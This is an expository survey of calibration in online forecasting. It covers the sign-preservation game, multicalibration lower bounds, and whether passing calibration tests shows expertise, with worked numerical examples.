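Qiao and Valiant turned the question of how many errors Nature can keep the forecaster from repairing into a game, the sign-preservation game. The cells in a row stand for chances of rain, from low on the left to high on the right. In each round, Nature chooses an empty cell and the forecaster writes + or − in it. A + means that it rained more often than forecast around that chance, and a − that it rained less often. The forecaster may then erase any + to the right of the chosen cell and any − to its left, because days with a lower chance of rain let him repair a surplus at a higher forecast, and days with a higher chance let him repair a deficit at a lower one. Nature tries to keep as many signs as possible, and the forecaster tries to leave as few as possible.

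If Nature goes through a board of seven cells from left to right, the forecaster writes − every time and can erase the previous sign in each new round, so only one sign is left after seven rounds. Nature does better with a binary search, which might go like this.

| Round | Cell | Sign | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 | + | · · · + + − · |

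After a +, Nature stays to the right, and after a −, it stays to the left, so the forecaster can't erase any of the three signs, whichever he writes. A fourth round would put signs at risk, since pointing to cell 7 would let him erase the − in cell 6, and pointing to cell 3 would let him erase both + signs.

A binary search keeps only about log₂ n signs on n cells. Nature can keep more by nesting one board inside another. On 49 cells, it treats each of seven blocks of seven cells as one cell of a larger board. It plays three rounds in each of three blocks, starting with the middle one. After each of the first two blocks, it moves to a block on the right if most of the signs it just placed are +, and otherwise to one on the left. The majority signs survive in the first two blocks, at least two in each, and all three survive in the last, so at least seven of the nine signs remain. A plain binary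 search on 49 cells keeps five. With another layer, at least 15 signs survive on 343 cells. As layers are added, the number of survivors grows as a power of the number of cells. Qiao and Valiant obtained their exponent by nesting a board of 255 cells on which eight signs survive.

Surviving signs translate into calibration error. Suppose Nature can save about n^β signs in n^α rounds on n cells. In the weather game, Dagan and colleagues make each round a period of about n² days with a fixed chance of rain, where neighbouring cells have chances of the order of 1/n apart. If the forecaster stays close to the true chance, luck leaves a gap of about √(n²) = n days. If he strays from it without repairing an older error, he adds about 1/n a day, which is again about n over the whole period. Each surviving sign therefore stands for an error of about n that he can't repair. Apart from logarithmic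 factors, the total error is n^(1+β) after n^(2+α) days, or

T^((1+β)/(2+α)).

Qiao and Valiant's less efficient conversion gave an exponent of 0.528 for their 255-cell board, while this formula would give about 0.535. Dagan and colleagues reach 0.54389 with a different strategy, in which Nature fixes all the weather before the first forecast.

### The forecaster's side of the board

Dagan and colleagues proved that Nature can't save a fixed share of n signs in n rounds. If it could, α and β would both be 1 and the error would be of order T^(2/3). They showed that even if Nature may reuse a cell after the forecaster has erased its sign, the forecaster can leave at most about n^(1−ε) signs, for some small positive ε.

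The forecaster splits the board in half, then splits each half in half, and so on. If Nature keeps moving between the two halves, he can repeatedly erase + signs on the right and − signs on the left. If Nature plays mostly in one half, the board is in effect smaller. The difficult case is when Nature finishes with the left half and then stays on the right. The forecaster can then erase all the − signs on the left at once and write − more often on the right. The extra − signs replace those he erased, and fewer + signs are added to the ones that remain on the left. He saves a constant factor in each case, and these savings multiply across the levels of halving to give a power of n.

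A good strategy on the board gives a good forecasting method. By the minimax argument, we may assume that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. If he can repair an old error by repeating the old forecast, he does. Otherwise he follows the board, forecasting slightly less than the true chance when the strategy places a + and slightly more when it places a −. These small errors are in directions he can probably reverse later. He needs fewer different forecasts than if he always forecast the true chance, which reduces the part of the error due to luck, and the surviving signs limit his deliberate errors.

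Dagan and colleagues obtained an exponent of 2/3 − ε/18, with ε unspecified. Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy for the board from four phases to two, which let them search for good parameters by computer. They also made the conversion more efficient, which changes the exponent to (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε). Their ε is about 0.034, which gives an exponent of 0.662942288.

Both proofs use the minimax theorem, so they don't provide a practical method. In July 2026 Zhang found an explicit algorithm with an error below T^(2/3). Each day it estimates the chance of rain, feeds the estimate into the procedure of Dagan and colleagues as if it were the true chance, and uses a Blackwell-style rule to control the difference between the estimates and the actual weather. Computer scientists call the algorithm efficient because its running time grows as a power of T, though it grows slightly faster than T^(7/2).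 For a million days that is more than 10²¹ operations, compared with about 10⁸ for Foster's simpler method.

### Calibration for every group

Computer scientists came to study calibration on many sets through work on fairness. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of some illness, and 200 develop it. The forecast is calibrated over all the patients. But if 150 of the 200 come from one group of 500 and 50 from the other, the risk was 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, so the forecast was too low for the first group and too high for the second.

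Qiao and Valiant trace the usual remedy to Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who in 2017 proposed calibrating predictions within each of a specified family of groups. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues extended this to every computationally identifiable subgroup and called it multicalibration. In that setting the system usually makes all its predictions at once, so it cannot offset earlier errors with later forecasts.

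In the daily version, a group is a checking rule. Each evening, the forecaster learns whatever the rules need to know about the next day, such as its date or the latest barometer reading. For each group, we calculate the total calibration error using only that group's days. The multicalibration error is the largest of these totals.

Hart's argument explains why adding groups slows calibration only slightly. Suppose the forecaster knows the chance of rain and rounds it to one of m values. Within a group, we can give each of the m values a plus or minus sign and add up the misses with those signs. The group's calibration error is the largest of the 2^m possible totals. Apart from rounding, each total is the result of a series of fair bets, and over T days the expected size of the largest of M such totals is at most √(T × ln(M)/2). For a million days, 100 values and one group, M is 2¹⁰⁰ and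 the bound is about 5,900. With a million groups, M is a million times larger, but the bound rises only to about 6,400. Rounding adds at most 5,000 in both cases.

According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), the best algorithms guarantee an error of T^(2/3) × √(log |G|) over T days for |G| groups, up to further logarithmic factors. The factor √(log |G|) is about 1.5 for ten groups and 3.7 for a million. The guarantee holds even when the groups depend on the forecast.

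### One copy for each combination

When the groups don't depend on the forecast and their number is fixed, a forecaster can keep the better exponent. Suppose the groups are Sundays, winter days and days after rain. Each evening the forecaster knows which groups the next day belongs to, and there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations, such as a winter Sunday after a dry day. He uses eight copies of the best method for the ordinary check, each run only on the days with one combination. Four of the copies cover Sundays, and the error on Sundays is at most the sum of their errors.

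If a method has an error of T^c over T days, then 2^k copies that share the T days, one for each combination of k groups, have a total error of at most 2^(k(1−c)) × T^c. With c = 0.663, the extra factor is about 2 for three groups, 10 for ten groups and 107 for twenty. None of these factors depends on T, so the exponent stays the same. The factor is smaller for groups that don't overlap. For example, the twelve months produce twelve combinations instead of 4,096, so the factor is 2.3.

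At realistic lengths this method does worse than honest rounding. Over a million days the better exponent reduces the error by about 5%, but adding the first group divides the days in two, which increases it by 26%. The method also fails when the number of groups grows with T. With log₂ T groups there can be as many combinations as days, and then no copy gets enough days to learn from. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that, in the worst case, any method that only combines forecasts from copies of an ordinary calibration algorithm needs a number of copies that grows exponentially with the number of groups.

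### Three groups that force T^(2/3)

This approach fails when a group depends on the forecast, because the forecaster doesn't know which copy to use until he has chosen the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, published in January 2026, proves that the loss is unavoidable. Nature can force an error of order T^(2/3) with just three non-overlapping groups of this kind.

The weather in the proof is not hostile at all. Nature fixes the chances of rain in advance and tells the forecaster what they are. For a million days, the chances might run through 25%, 26%, …, 75% in a repeating cycle, so that each occurs on about 19,600 days. The checker also knows the cycle and sorts the days by how far the forecast is from the true chance. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the groups are

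- overshooting, when the forecast is at least 0.2 points above the true chance
- undershooting, when it is at least 0.2 points below
- honest, when it is within 0.2 points.

Suppose the forecaster is never honest, so his probability of rain is always at least 0.002 above or below what he should expect. Overshooting and undershooting days are in separate groups, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Over a million days, the expected errors in the two groups add up to at least 2,000, so at least one group has an expected error of 1,000 or more.

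Now suppose he is always honest. For each of the 51 chances, luck typically produces a gap of about 54 days, or about 2,700 in total. These gaps can't cancel, because the margin is less than half the distance between neighbouring chances, so days with different chances never share a forecast value. By adjusting his forecasts within the margin, he can offset at most 0.002 a day, or 2,000 in total, which leaves an error of about 700 or more.

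Mixing honest and dishonest days doesn't help him. If he is dishonest on at least a quarter of the days, the overshooting and undershooting groups still have an error proportional to T times the margin. If he is dishonest on fewer, then at least half of all days belong to chances for which he is honest at least half the time. For each of these chances, the part due to luck still grows like the square root of the number of days, even if he is honest about, say, 43% only until its gap happens to be small. Each honest day has an expected miss of about zero whatever came before, so it raises the expected square of the part due to luck by at least 3/16, as in the proof of Dawid's theorem. A bound on the fourth power shows that this part can't be nearly always tiny and occasionally enormous.

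For general T, the proof uses about T^(1/3) different chances and a margin of order T^(−1/3). The error is then of order T^(2/3) however the forecaster behaves.

With these three groups, a forecaster can no longer make the repairs that allowed an error of order T^0.663 in the ordinary check. In that check, a forecaster who had seen too little rain on the days forecast at 42% could reduce the deficit by saying 42% on a day when the chance was 43%. Now that day counts in the undershooting group, while the deficit is in the honest group and doesn't shrink. Even a forecaster who knows every chance exactly can't avoid an error of order T^(2/3), and honest rounding is close to the best possible strategy.

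### Many groups that ignore the forecast

Groups that don't depend on the forecast can have the same effect if there are enough of them. The second construction in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* uses the group of all days and on the order of log³ T other groups. The expected values again run through a known cycle. The outcome is now a quantity, such as the fraction of the day during which it rains, that lies a quarter above or below the day's expected value.

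The checker can still detect the forecaster's deviations indirectly, although he can no longer sort days by the size of the deviation. Suppose someone says 50% both on days when the true value is 40% and on days when it is 60%. The errors cancel over all days, but they show up in a group that contains only the days with true values below 50%. To cover every possible forecast, the checker would need such a group for every threshold. The construction instead uses a small random selection of Walsh functions, which are patterns of +1 and −1 along the list of true values. Each pattern divides the list into two groups, and the selected patterns can be combined to approximate every threshold closely enough. So if the error is small on all the groups, the forecasts must be close to the true values on average.

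Such a forecaster has to use many different forecast values because the true values are spread out, and luck leaves a gap at each one. The longest part of the proof shows that the forecaster can do little to prevent these gaps by choosing forecast values based on past luck. The resulting lower bound is T^(2/3) / (C log² T), where C is a constant.

| Groups checked | Forecaster can guarantee | Nature can force |
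|---|---|---|
| All days only | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| A fixed number that ignore the forecast | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| About log³ T that ignore the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Three that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and in the third row the logarithms matter. For a million days, log² T is about 190, which reduces that row's lower bound to about 50, compared with 1,834 for all days alone. The third row's bound is the larger of the two only after about 10³⁰ days. When the number of groups grows with T but more slowly than log³ T, the best exponent is still unknown.

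### A list that never ends

A rate such as T^(2/3) × √(log |G|) does not apply directly to an infinite list of rules, because |G| is infinite. A forecaster can still pass every rule on a countable list in the limit, but there is no single date by which it passes them all.

The logarithm does make the wait much shorter than the weighted-sum method suggested. Fix a number of days T and let the forecaster accept a 1% risk of failure. He divides this risk among the rules, giving rule k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality and Hart's argument, some method then keeps the total error on every rule k at once to at most

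√(T × ln(200k(k + 1))/2),

apart from a rounding error that he can make as small as he likes. The error falls to 0.1 a day after the following number of days.

| Place in the list | Weighted sums, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | Hart's argument, 99% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1.01 million | 730 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ | 1,650 |

Unlike the weighted-sum guarantee, which is certain and comes with a simple algorithm, this one has a small chance of failure and requires the number of days to be fixed in advance. But it depends far less on the order in which the sets are listed.

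The wait must still grow with a rule's place on the list. As in the earlier example of the first ten days, the first 2^T places may contain a rule for every set of dates in the first T days. If a fair coin decides the weather, one of those rules will select days on which the forecasts are miscalibrated. So for the rule at place k, the forecaster may have to wait about log₂ k days before any guarantee is possible, and he cannot hope for better than a wait proportional to log k.

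### Counting selections instead of rules

Many infinite families are easier than this because their rules mostly select the same days. *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, by Foster, Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari, therefore counts selections instead of rules. It measures the error on the worst rule, without adding up errors over forecast values.

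Some rules select the days when the forecast lies in a given band, say between 37.2% and 51%. There are infinitely many bands, but if the forecaster uses 100 values, they pick out only 5,051 different sets of values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for rules that may pick any set. Over T days, the error on the worst band rule grows roughly like √T, up to a logarithm, while the paper's bound for arbitrary sets grows like T^(2/3).

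This explains why ordinary calibration with sharp bins is so slow. Its total error is the sum of the gaps at each forecast value. The values where it rained too often form one set, the values where it rained too rarely form another, and at least half of the error comes from one of these sets. Checking the total therefore amounts to checking every set of values. A checker who cares only about bands of values can have the faster rate, but not one better than √T, because a fair coin forces an error of that order even with only two rules, one for forecasts of at least 50% and one for the rest.

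The paper measures the richness of a family by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of forecast values from which the family's rules can pick out every possible subset. For bands it is 2, since no band contains the outer two of three values without the middle one. If the dimension is d, the number of selections from N values grows no faster than N to the power d, so the logarithm of that number grows at most in proportion to d log N.

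Rules that also depend on the past may need a different measure, the Littlestone dimension. It is defined by a game in which an opponent describes situations one at a time, each consisting of a past record and a forecast, and decides after each whether the rule selects that day. The dimension is the largest number of steps for which the opponent can choose situations so that, whatever the decisions, some rule in the family fits them all. Rules of the form "select the day if the forecast is at least c" have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 1, but on a grid of seven values their Littlestone dimension is 3, by the same binary search that saved three signs on the seven-cell board. The bound on the error per day is of order √(d × log T/T), where d is now the Littlestone dimension.

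A family of rules grows very quickly with the number of past days the rules can use. If they depend on the weather of the last ten days, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ten-day records and so 2^1,024, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules. The logarithm of that number is only about 710, so by the calculation used above for groups, a forecaster can keep the expected error on the worst rule to about 0.019 a day over a million days. With a memory of twenty days, the bound is useless because there are more possible records than the million days.

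The rules can look back further if they are simple. The paper considers rules that a program of length ℓ can carry out in U steps of arithmetic, looking back at most m days. A forecaster can be calibrated on all of these rules as long as m × ℓ × U grows more slowly than T. The proof again uses the minimax theorem and gives no fast algorithm. Some limit on the length of the programs is needed, because a program as long as the weather record could contain a list of the rainy days.

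## Does passing many such checks show that the forecaster knows anything?

Suppose a tester writes down 100 outcome-based checking rules and follows a forecaster for 10,000 days. For each rule she adds up outcome minus forecast over the selected days, and she passes the forecaster if none of the 100 totals exceeds 1,000 in absolute value. An expert who reports the true chance of rain every day has less than a one in 10⁸⁴ chance of failing, by the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality. But someone who uses the weighted-sum method, with weight 1/100 on each rule, is certain to pass without knowing anything about the weather.

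Game theorists want such a test to pass the truth, meaning that someone who forecasts by the true probability law fails with at most a small probability ε, whatever that law is. They also want it to be hard to game. A test is manipulable if someone who knows only the test can randomize his forecasts so that he is unlikely to fail, whatever the weather. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing". Dawid's 1982 theorem shows that any countable list of checking rules passes the truth, and the theorems of Lehrer and of Smorodinsky and colleagues show that any such list is manipulable.

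Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 300 would not help the tester. The expert would still fail with a probability of at most about three in a million, and the weighted-sum method would no longer guarantee a pass, but another method would.

### Tests with a deadline

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that any test ending after a fixed number of days is manipulable if an expert who knows the true law passes it with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that law is. Some randomising forecaster then passes with at least that probability on every sequence. So with a limit of 300, someone who doesn't know the law can also keep his risk of failing at or below three in a million.

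The proof resembles Hart's but assumes less. Think of the test as a game in which the forecaster picks a theory, meaning a forecast for every possible record, and Nature picks the weather. The forecaster wins if he passes. Suppose Nature had to announce its lottery over weather sequences first. That lottery is itself a probability law, so the forecaster could adopt it as his theory and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes the truth. The minimax theorem then gives him a single lottery over theories that does as well against every sequence. (There are infinitely many theories, so Sandroni uses a version of the theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953.)

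The argument works because Nature gains nothing by choosing among probability laws at random. If it tosses a coin once to decide whether the chance of rain will be 80% every day or 20% every day, the result is another probability law, under which the chance of rain is 50% on the first day and 68% on the second if the first was rainy. A forecaster who knows about the coin toss can forecast exactly these probabilities.

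In a one-day test, the forecaster can pass without randomising by saying 50%. A tester who rejected that forecast after rain would reject a correct 50% forecast half the time, so with ε below one half she has to pass it whether or not it rains. Over ten days, a forecaster who says 50% every day gives each of the 1,024 possible records the same probability, so with ε = 5% the tester may reject him on at most 51 of them. Nature could choose one of those 51, so the forecaster randomises over theories to protect himself.

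Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives an example of how a simple lottery can let a forecaster pass a test without knowing anything. The tester has a benchmark theory that gives every ten-day record some probability, and she passes a forecaster if his theory gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did. He can draw one of the 1,024 records at random, declare it impossible, and scale up the benchmark's probabilities for all the others. He then fails only if the record he drew occurs, which has a chance of one in 1,024 whatever the weather. The test would also fail an expert who rightly agrees with the benchmark, but the example shows that beating a standard by a tiny margin is no evidence of knowledge.

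Keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester either, as Foster and Vohra point out. If the forecaster knows which tests she might use and how likely each is, he can treat her choice as one test that begins with a random draw, and that test also passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities.

### Betting against the forecaster

In 2005 Vovk and Shafer proved a more general theorem than Sandroni's. A gambler starts with £1, bets against the forecasts and may never go into debt. They showed that a forecaster who randomises can stop the gambler from becoming infinitely rich.

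Any test that a true expert is likely to pass can be turned into such a gambler. If the expert fails with a probability of at most 5%, the gambler can bet so that his £1 becomes at least £20 on every record the tester would reject. To pass, the forecaster needs to keep the gambler's expected capital from growing. Each day the gambler must first say what he would stake at every possible forecast. If the forecaster knew the chance of rain, he could announce it and every bet would be fair. By the minimax theorem, even a forecaster who doesn't know the chance can therefore draw his forecast from a lottery that keeps the gambler's expected gain as close to zero as he likes, whether or not it rains. If the gambler's capital stays at about £1 on average, it reaches £20 with a probability of at most about 5%, so the forecaster's risk of rejection has practically the same limit as the expert's.

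This proves Sandroni's theorem again in a simple case, and the forecaster can follow the method from day to day. The method works even if the gambler doesn't settle on a test in advance, uses news that arrives along the way, or changes his strategy on a whim.

As on Ville's sequences, the gambler can also profit from failures too small to show in the error per day. Suppose the forecaster says 50% every day, while the true chance of rain is slightly higher and falls towards 50%, so that after n days the number of rainy days exceeds n/2 by about n^(3/4). The error per day goes to zero, so the forecaster is calibrated. But after a million days the surplus is about 31,600, whereas it would typically be around 500 if his probabilities were right. A gambler who bets a suitably shrinking share of his money on rain gets as rich as he likes.

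For any event that a theory gives probability zero, some gambler betting at the theory's odds grows infinitely rich if the event happens. To keep every gambler on a countable list from growing infinitely rich, a forecaster must therefore satisfy laws of probability that go beyond matching frequencies. These include the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how large the swings in a run of fair coin tosses should be.

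Vovk and Shafer conclude that the claim that a sequence follows some unknown probability law has very little content, because a forecaster can make any sequence look as though it follows one. They suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

### Agreeing with the past and agreeing with the future

Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*, show that notions of calibration are equivalent to notions of merging, in which the forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones. Whether a calibrated forecaster ends up knowing the true chances depends on which checking rules the forecaster must pass.

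Their rules, as Lehrer describes them, look at past outcomes each evening and decide whether to check the next day at all and, if so, which event to check, such as rain or fog. Every such rule counts, whether or not a program could carry it out. In its simplest form, the equivalence is with what game theorists call weak merging:

*A forecaster passes each of these rules with probability one under the true law if and only if, with probability one, his forecast for the next day approaches the true chance.*

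If the forecasts approach the true chances, they pass the checks, because by Dawid's theorem the true chances match the frequencies on any selected set of days. Conversely, suppose the forecasts have a positive probability of being at least 0.1 too high on infinitely many days. One of the rules selects exactly those days, and the forecaster fails on them for the same reason that two forecasters who keep disagreeing can't both pass.

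That rule compares the forecast with the true chance, so the tester can write it down only if she already knows the true law. Otherwise she has to fix a countable list of rules in advance, and a forecaster can prepare for that list. Lehrer's deterministic forecaster always says 0% or 100% and passes every outcome-based rule on the list. If it rains exactly when he says 0%, his average forecast on each listed set of days still approaches the frequency of rain, but every forecast is wrong, and anyone who knows his method can predict the weather perfectly.

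According to Foster and Vohra, a forecaster who is calibrated on countably many sets can look back from some distant day and find his forecasts consistent with what happened, whereas merging means that, from some distant day on, his forecasts will be consistent with what will happen. They add that a test with uncountably many rules could therefore tell the expert from the ignorant. This claim needs care, because the equivalence requires the forecaster to pass each rule with probability one, not to pass all the rules at once on the actual weather. No forecaster can pass them all at once when the weather is a matter of chance, even if he knows every true probability.

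Weak merging concerns only the near future, whereas the merging that Blackwell and Dubins defined in 1962 requires agreement about the entire future, including events that depend on infinitely many days. A forecaster who says 50% plus 1/(3√t) on day t, when the true chance is always 50%, merges weakly and passes every one of these checks. He doesn't merge in the stronger sense, because the squares of his errors have an infinite sum. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), by Lehrer and Smorodinsky, introduced a still weaker notion, almost weak merging, which lets the forecaster be wrong on a set of days whose share of all days shrinks to zero. A forecaster who is badly wrong only on the square-numbered days satisfies it, although he would fail a check on those days alone.

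### Tests that may never give a verdict

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the test has a deadline, so one way around it is to let the tester take as long as she likes to reject a forecaster. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg constructed the first such test in 2006. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one that passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities and that nobody can game.

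Pomatto gives a simple version with white and black swans, which can be restated in terms of the weather. The forecaster hands over his complete theory at the start. The tester works out the probability it gives to rain on each of the first n days followed, at some later time, by a dry day. This probability tends to zero as n grows. She chooses the first n at which it is below ε, and rejects the forecaster if it rains on all of those n days and a dry day comes later. A true expert fails with a probability below ε. If the forecaster says 50% every day, the probability is 1/2ⁿ, so with ε = 5% she chooses n = 5.

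Suppose an ignorant forecaster picks his theory at random. Each theory he might pick has its own n, and there is some number N that is at least as large as n with probability 99%. If it rains for N days and then stays dry for one, the tester rejects him with probability 99%. He can make N as large as he likes by changing how he picks, but N is always finite, so no random choice of theory protects him against every sequence.

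Nobody would want to use this test, because it passes everybody if the first day is dry, even a forecaster who was certain of rain that day and whose theory had n above zero. A tester can repeat the construction around every sequence that ends in uninterrupted rain, dividing ε among them. Then, whatever the weather has been so far, some continuation leads to rejection. But there is still no date by which an ignorant forecaster must have failed, and he can reasonably hope that no such continuation will occur, since the tester is guaranteed only that one exists.

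The test also depends on seeing the entire theory. To find n, the tester needs to know what the forecaster would have said after long spells of rain that may never happen, whereas a weather forecaster announces only one number each evening. Shmaya proved in 2008 that if the tester may use only the forecasts actually announced along with the weather, then practically every test she could define that passes the truth is manipulable, even without a deadline. ("Practically" covers the tests that mathematicians call Borel. Foster and Vohra note that whether any others escape depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts.)

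Pomatto finds that the step where the probability of the story tends to zero also assumes countable additivity, the rule that Bayesians can give up if they want to doubt their own calibration. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives some positive probability to endless rain must become almost certain of it after enough rainy days. Pomatto describes this as a form of faith in induction, which the tester relies on every forecaster having.

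### Limits on what the expert may believe

Another approach is to accept only certain kinds of theory. In the simplest case, the tester accepts only theories in which the chance of rain is the same every day, and the forecaster names that chance in advance. She watches 1,000 days and passes him if the frequency of rain differs from his number by less than 5 percentage points. A forecaster who knows the chance passes with a probability of more than 99%. An ignorant forecaster might pick his number at random. To pass at frequencies of 5%, 15%, …, 95%, he would need numbers from ten ranges that don't overlap, so there is at least one range from which he picks with a probability of 10% or less. If the frequency of rain is the one for that range, he probably fails.

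This test reaches a verdict by a fixed date, and a forecaster who knows nothing can't contrive to pass it, because the permitted theories don't include mixtures. If the chance of rain is drawn at random from 80% and 20%, the forecaster may not announce that lottery as his theory, so Sandroni's proof fails. But the tester also rejects every expert who knows that rain tends to follow rain.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, allow a wider class of theories, the exchangeable ones. A theory is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two records with the same number of rainy days, whatever their order. By de Finetti's theorem, someone who holds such a theory believes that the chance of rain is constant but unknown, and has an opinion about its value. The class includes mixtures, so every test with a deadline is again manipulable. Without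 a deadline, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that passes a forecaster who uses the true theory, whenever that theory is exchangeable, and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. The test uses only the forecasts actually announced.

If the forecaster's theory is exchangeable, the tester can work out from a single infinite record what the forecaster would have said in any other weather, which she can't do for theories in general. Multiplying the daily forecasts for what actually happened gives the probability of the whole record so far. Under an exchangeable theory, this is the average of xʳ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʳ over the forecaster's opinion about the unknown chance x of rain, where r is the number of rainy days out of n. Knowing this average for every n is enough to determine that opinion, and the opinion determines the forecasts in any weather.

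Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a different restriction, which Foster and Vohra describe. The truth must be learnable from the data, and at some point new evidence must stop mattering much for predictions about the distant future. The forecaster has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp predictions of long-run frequencies. Only an informed forecaster can do this. In all these tests, the tester is assumed to know something already about what the weather can be like, so she no longer judges the forecaster on the record alone.

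### Limits on the forecaster's computing power

Sandroni's forecaster needs a strategy from a game with an enormous number of possible plans. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used that difficulty in 2009 to design a test that is quick to run but hard to cheat. In Foster and Vohra's summary, the tester reads the wet and dry days as binary digits. The early digits form a large number, and the later ones form a list of its possible factors. Whenever the list is correct, the tester fails any forecaster who didn't give that list a high probability.

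A forecaster who reports the true probabilities will probably pass the test, because correct factors seldom appear when the true law makes them unlikely. To pass without knowing the true law, a forecaster has to find the factors himself, while the tester only has to multiply them. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor large numbers quickly. An ignorant forecaster could therefore pass in principle, but no one has shown how to do it in practice.

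This result doesn't make calibration evidence of knowledge, because Foster's method and the weighted-sum method can be calibrated with little computation and without knowing anything about what they forecast. The result does support comparing the forecaster's effort with the tester's. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster.

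### Comparing two experts

A tester can check two forecasters against each other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, do this with a test called cross-calibration, which groups days by both forecasts. One group might contain all the days on which one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain and the other gave 30%. The frequency of rain on those days can't match both numbers, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster fails.

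An expert who knows the true law passes with probability one, whatever the others do. A false expert can therefore pass only if his forecasts are close to the true expert's on all but finitely many days. Randomizing his forecasts no longer protects him, because he would have to guess what the true expert will forecast that same day. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy he uses, he fails with probability one under all true laws except a meagre set. He can still pass if the climate is simple enough to learn from the true expert's past forecasts. For example, if rain follows rain 80% of the time, he can notice that she forecasts 80% after rain and copy her.

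Another test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a test of this kind in 2008, and *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) also arrives at one. In the persistent weather, suppose one forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, and the other always says 50%. The ratio in favour of the informed forecaster is multiplied by 1.6 on each day when the weather persists and by 0.4 on each day when it changes, so after 30 days it is typically above 300. The informed forecaster is also largely protected from bad luck. Under the true law, the ratio in favour of a rival behaves like the capital of a gambler making fair bets, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A forecaster who only rules out one record in 1,024, as in Pomatto's example, raises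 the ratio in their favour by only about 0.1%.

These comparisons need a forecaster who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a result of Olszewski and Sandroni that if a test always selects a forecaster who knows the truth, then several forecasters who know nothing can independently produce false forecasts that pass it. Feinberg and Stewart avoid this with a stricter form of cross-calibration, in which two false experts almost never pass together, except on a small set of weather sequences. The stricter form fails some true experts, so it gives up the requirement that every honest expert pass.

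### What a pass and a failure are worth

Foster and Hart take the negative results as a reason to stop using calibration to identify expertise, since anyone can make the calibration score arbitrarily small. They would instead judge forecasters by the Brier score, which also measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

The negative results don't affect what a failure means. An honest expert fails the tester's list only by rare bad luck, and a forecaster who fails has seen an event that his own probabilities made almost impossible. Dawid treated such a failure as grounds for doubting a theory. Failures are also common among people who aren't trying to pass the test. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to good outcomes that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave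 70% to bad ones that came true 12% of the time.

A pass is evidence of knowledge to the extent that an expert is more likely to pass than the kind of non-expert the forecaster might be. An expert is no more likely to pass than a strategist who knows the list of rules, so a pass is no evidence that the forecaster is an expert rather than a strategist. But an expert is far more likely to pass than someone like Tetlock's pundits, who gives his sincere but poor judgments, so a pass can be strong evidence of knowledge if that is the alternative. The tester therefore has to judge whether the forecaster knew the rules and had a reason to tailor his forecasts to them, which she can't determine from the record.

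Even the strategist, who knew nothing about the weather when he started, knows something about it by the time he passes, because he has to adjust his average forecast to every pattern on the list to pass.

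## Do these requirements serve people who act on forecasts, and do they reward honesty?

Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may not care what the forecaster knows, as long as she does well by following the forecasts. Say that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother for her and getting wet is 4. If the chance of rain is q, leaving the umbrella at home means 4q units of bother on average, so she should take it when q is above 25%. She doesn't know q, so she takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is 25% or more.

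If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 of every 100 days with a forecast of 30%. Carrying the umbrella on all those days costs her 100, and leaving it at home would have cost 120. On 100 days with a forecast of 20%, leaving it at home costs 80, and carrying it would have cost 100. So she would have saved nothing by switching her action on all the days with a given forecast. Game theorists call the most she could have saved by such switches her regret. If it had rained on only 20 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%, leaving the umbrella at home on those days would have cost 80, so her regret would have been 20.

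Her regret can't be large if the calibration error is small. Take the days with forecast p, and let q be the frequency of rain on them. She regrets carrying the umbrella only if p is at least 25% and q is below 25%. Leaving it at home would then have reduced her loss by 1 − 4q a day, which equals 4 × (0.25 − q) and so is at most 4 × (p − q). The same reasoning covers the days when she left it at home. Her total regret is therefore at most four times the total calibration error. With an error of 10,000 over a million days, her regret is at most 0.04 a day. The forecaster doesn't need to know her losses. Someone who loses 50 from a soaking has the same guarantee with 50 in place of 4.

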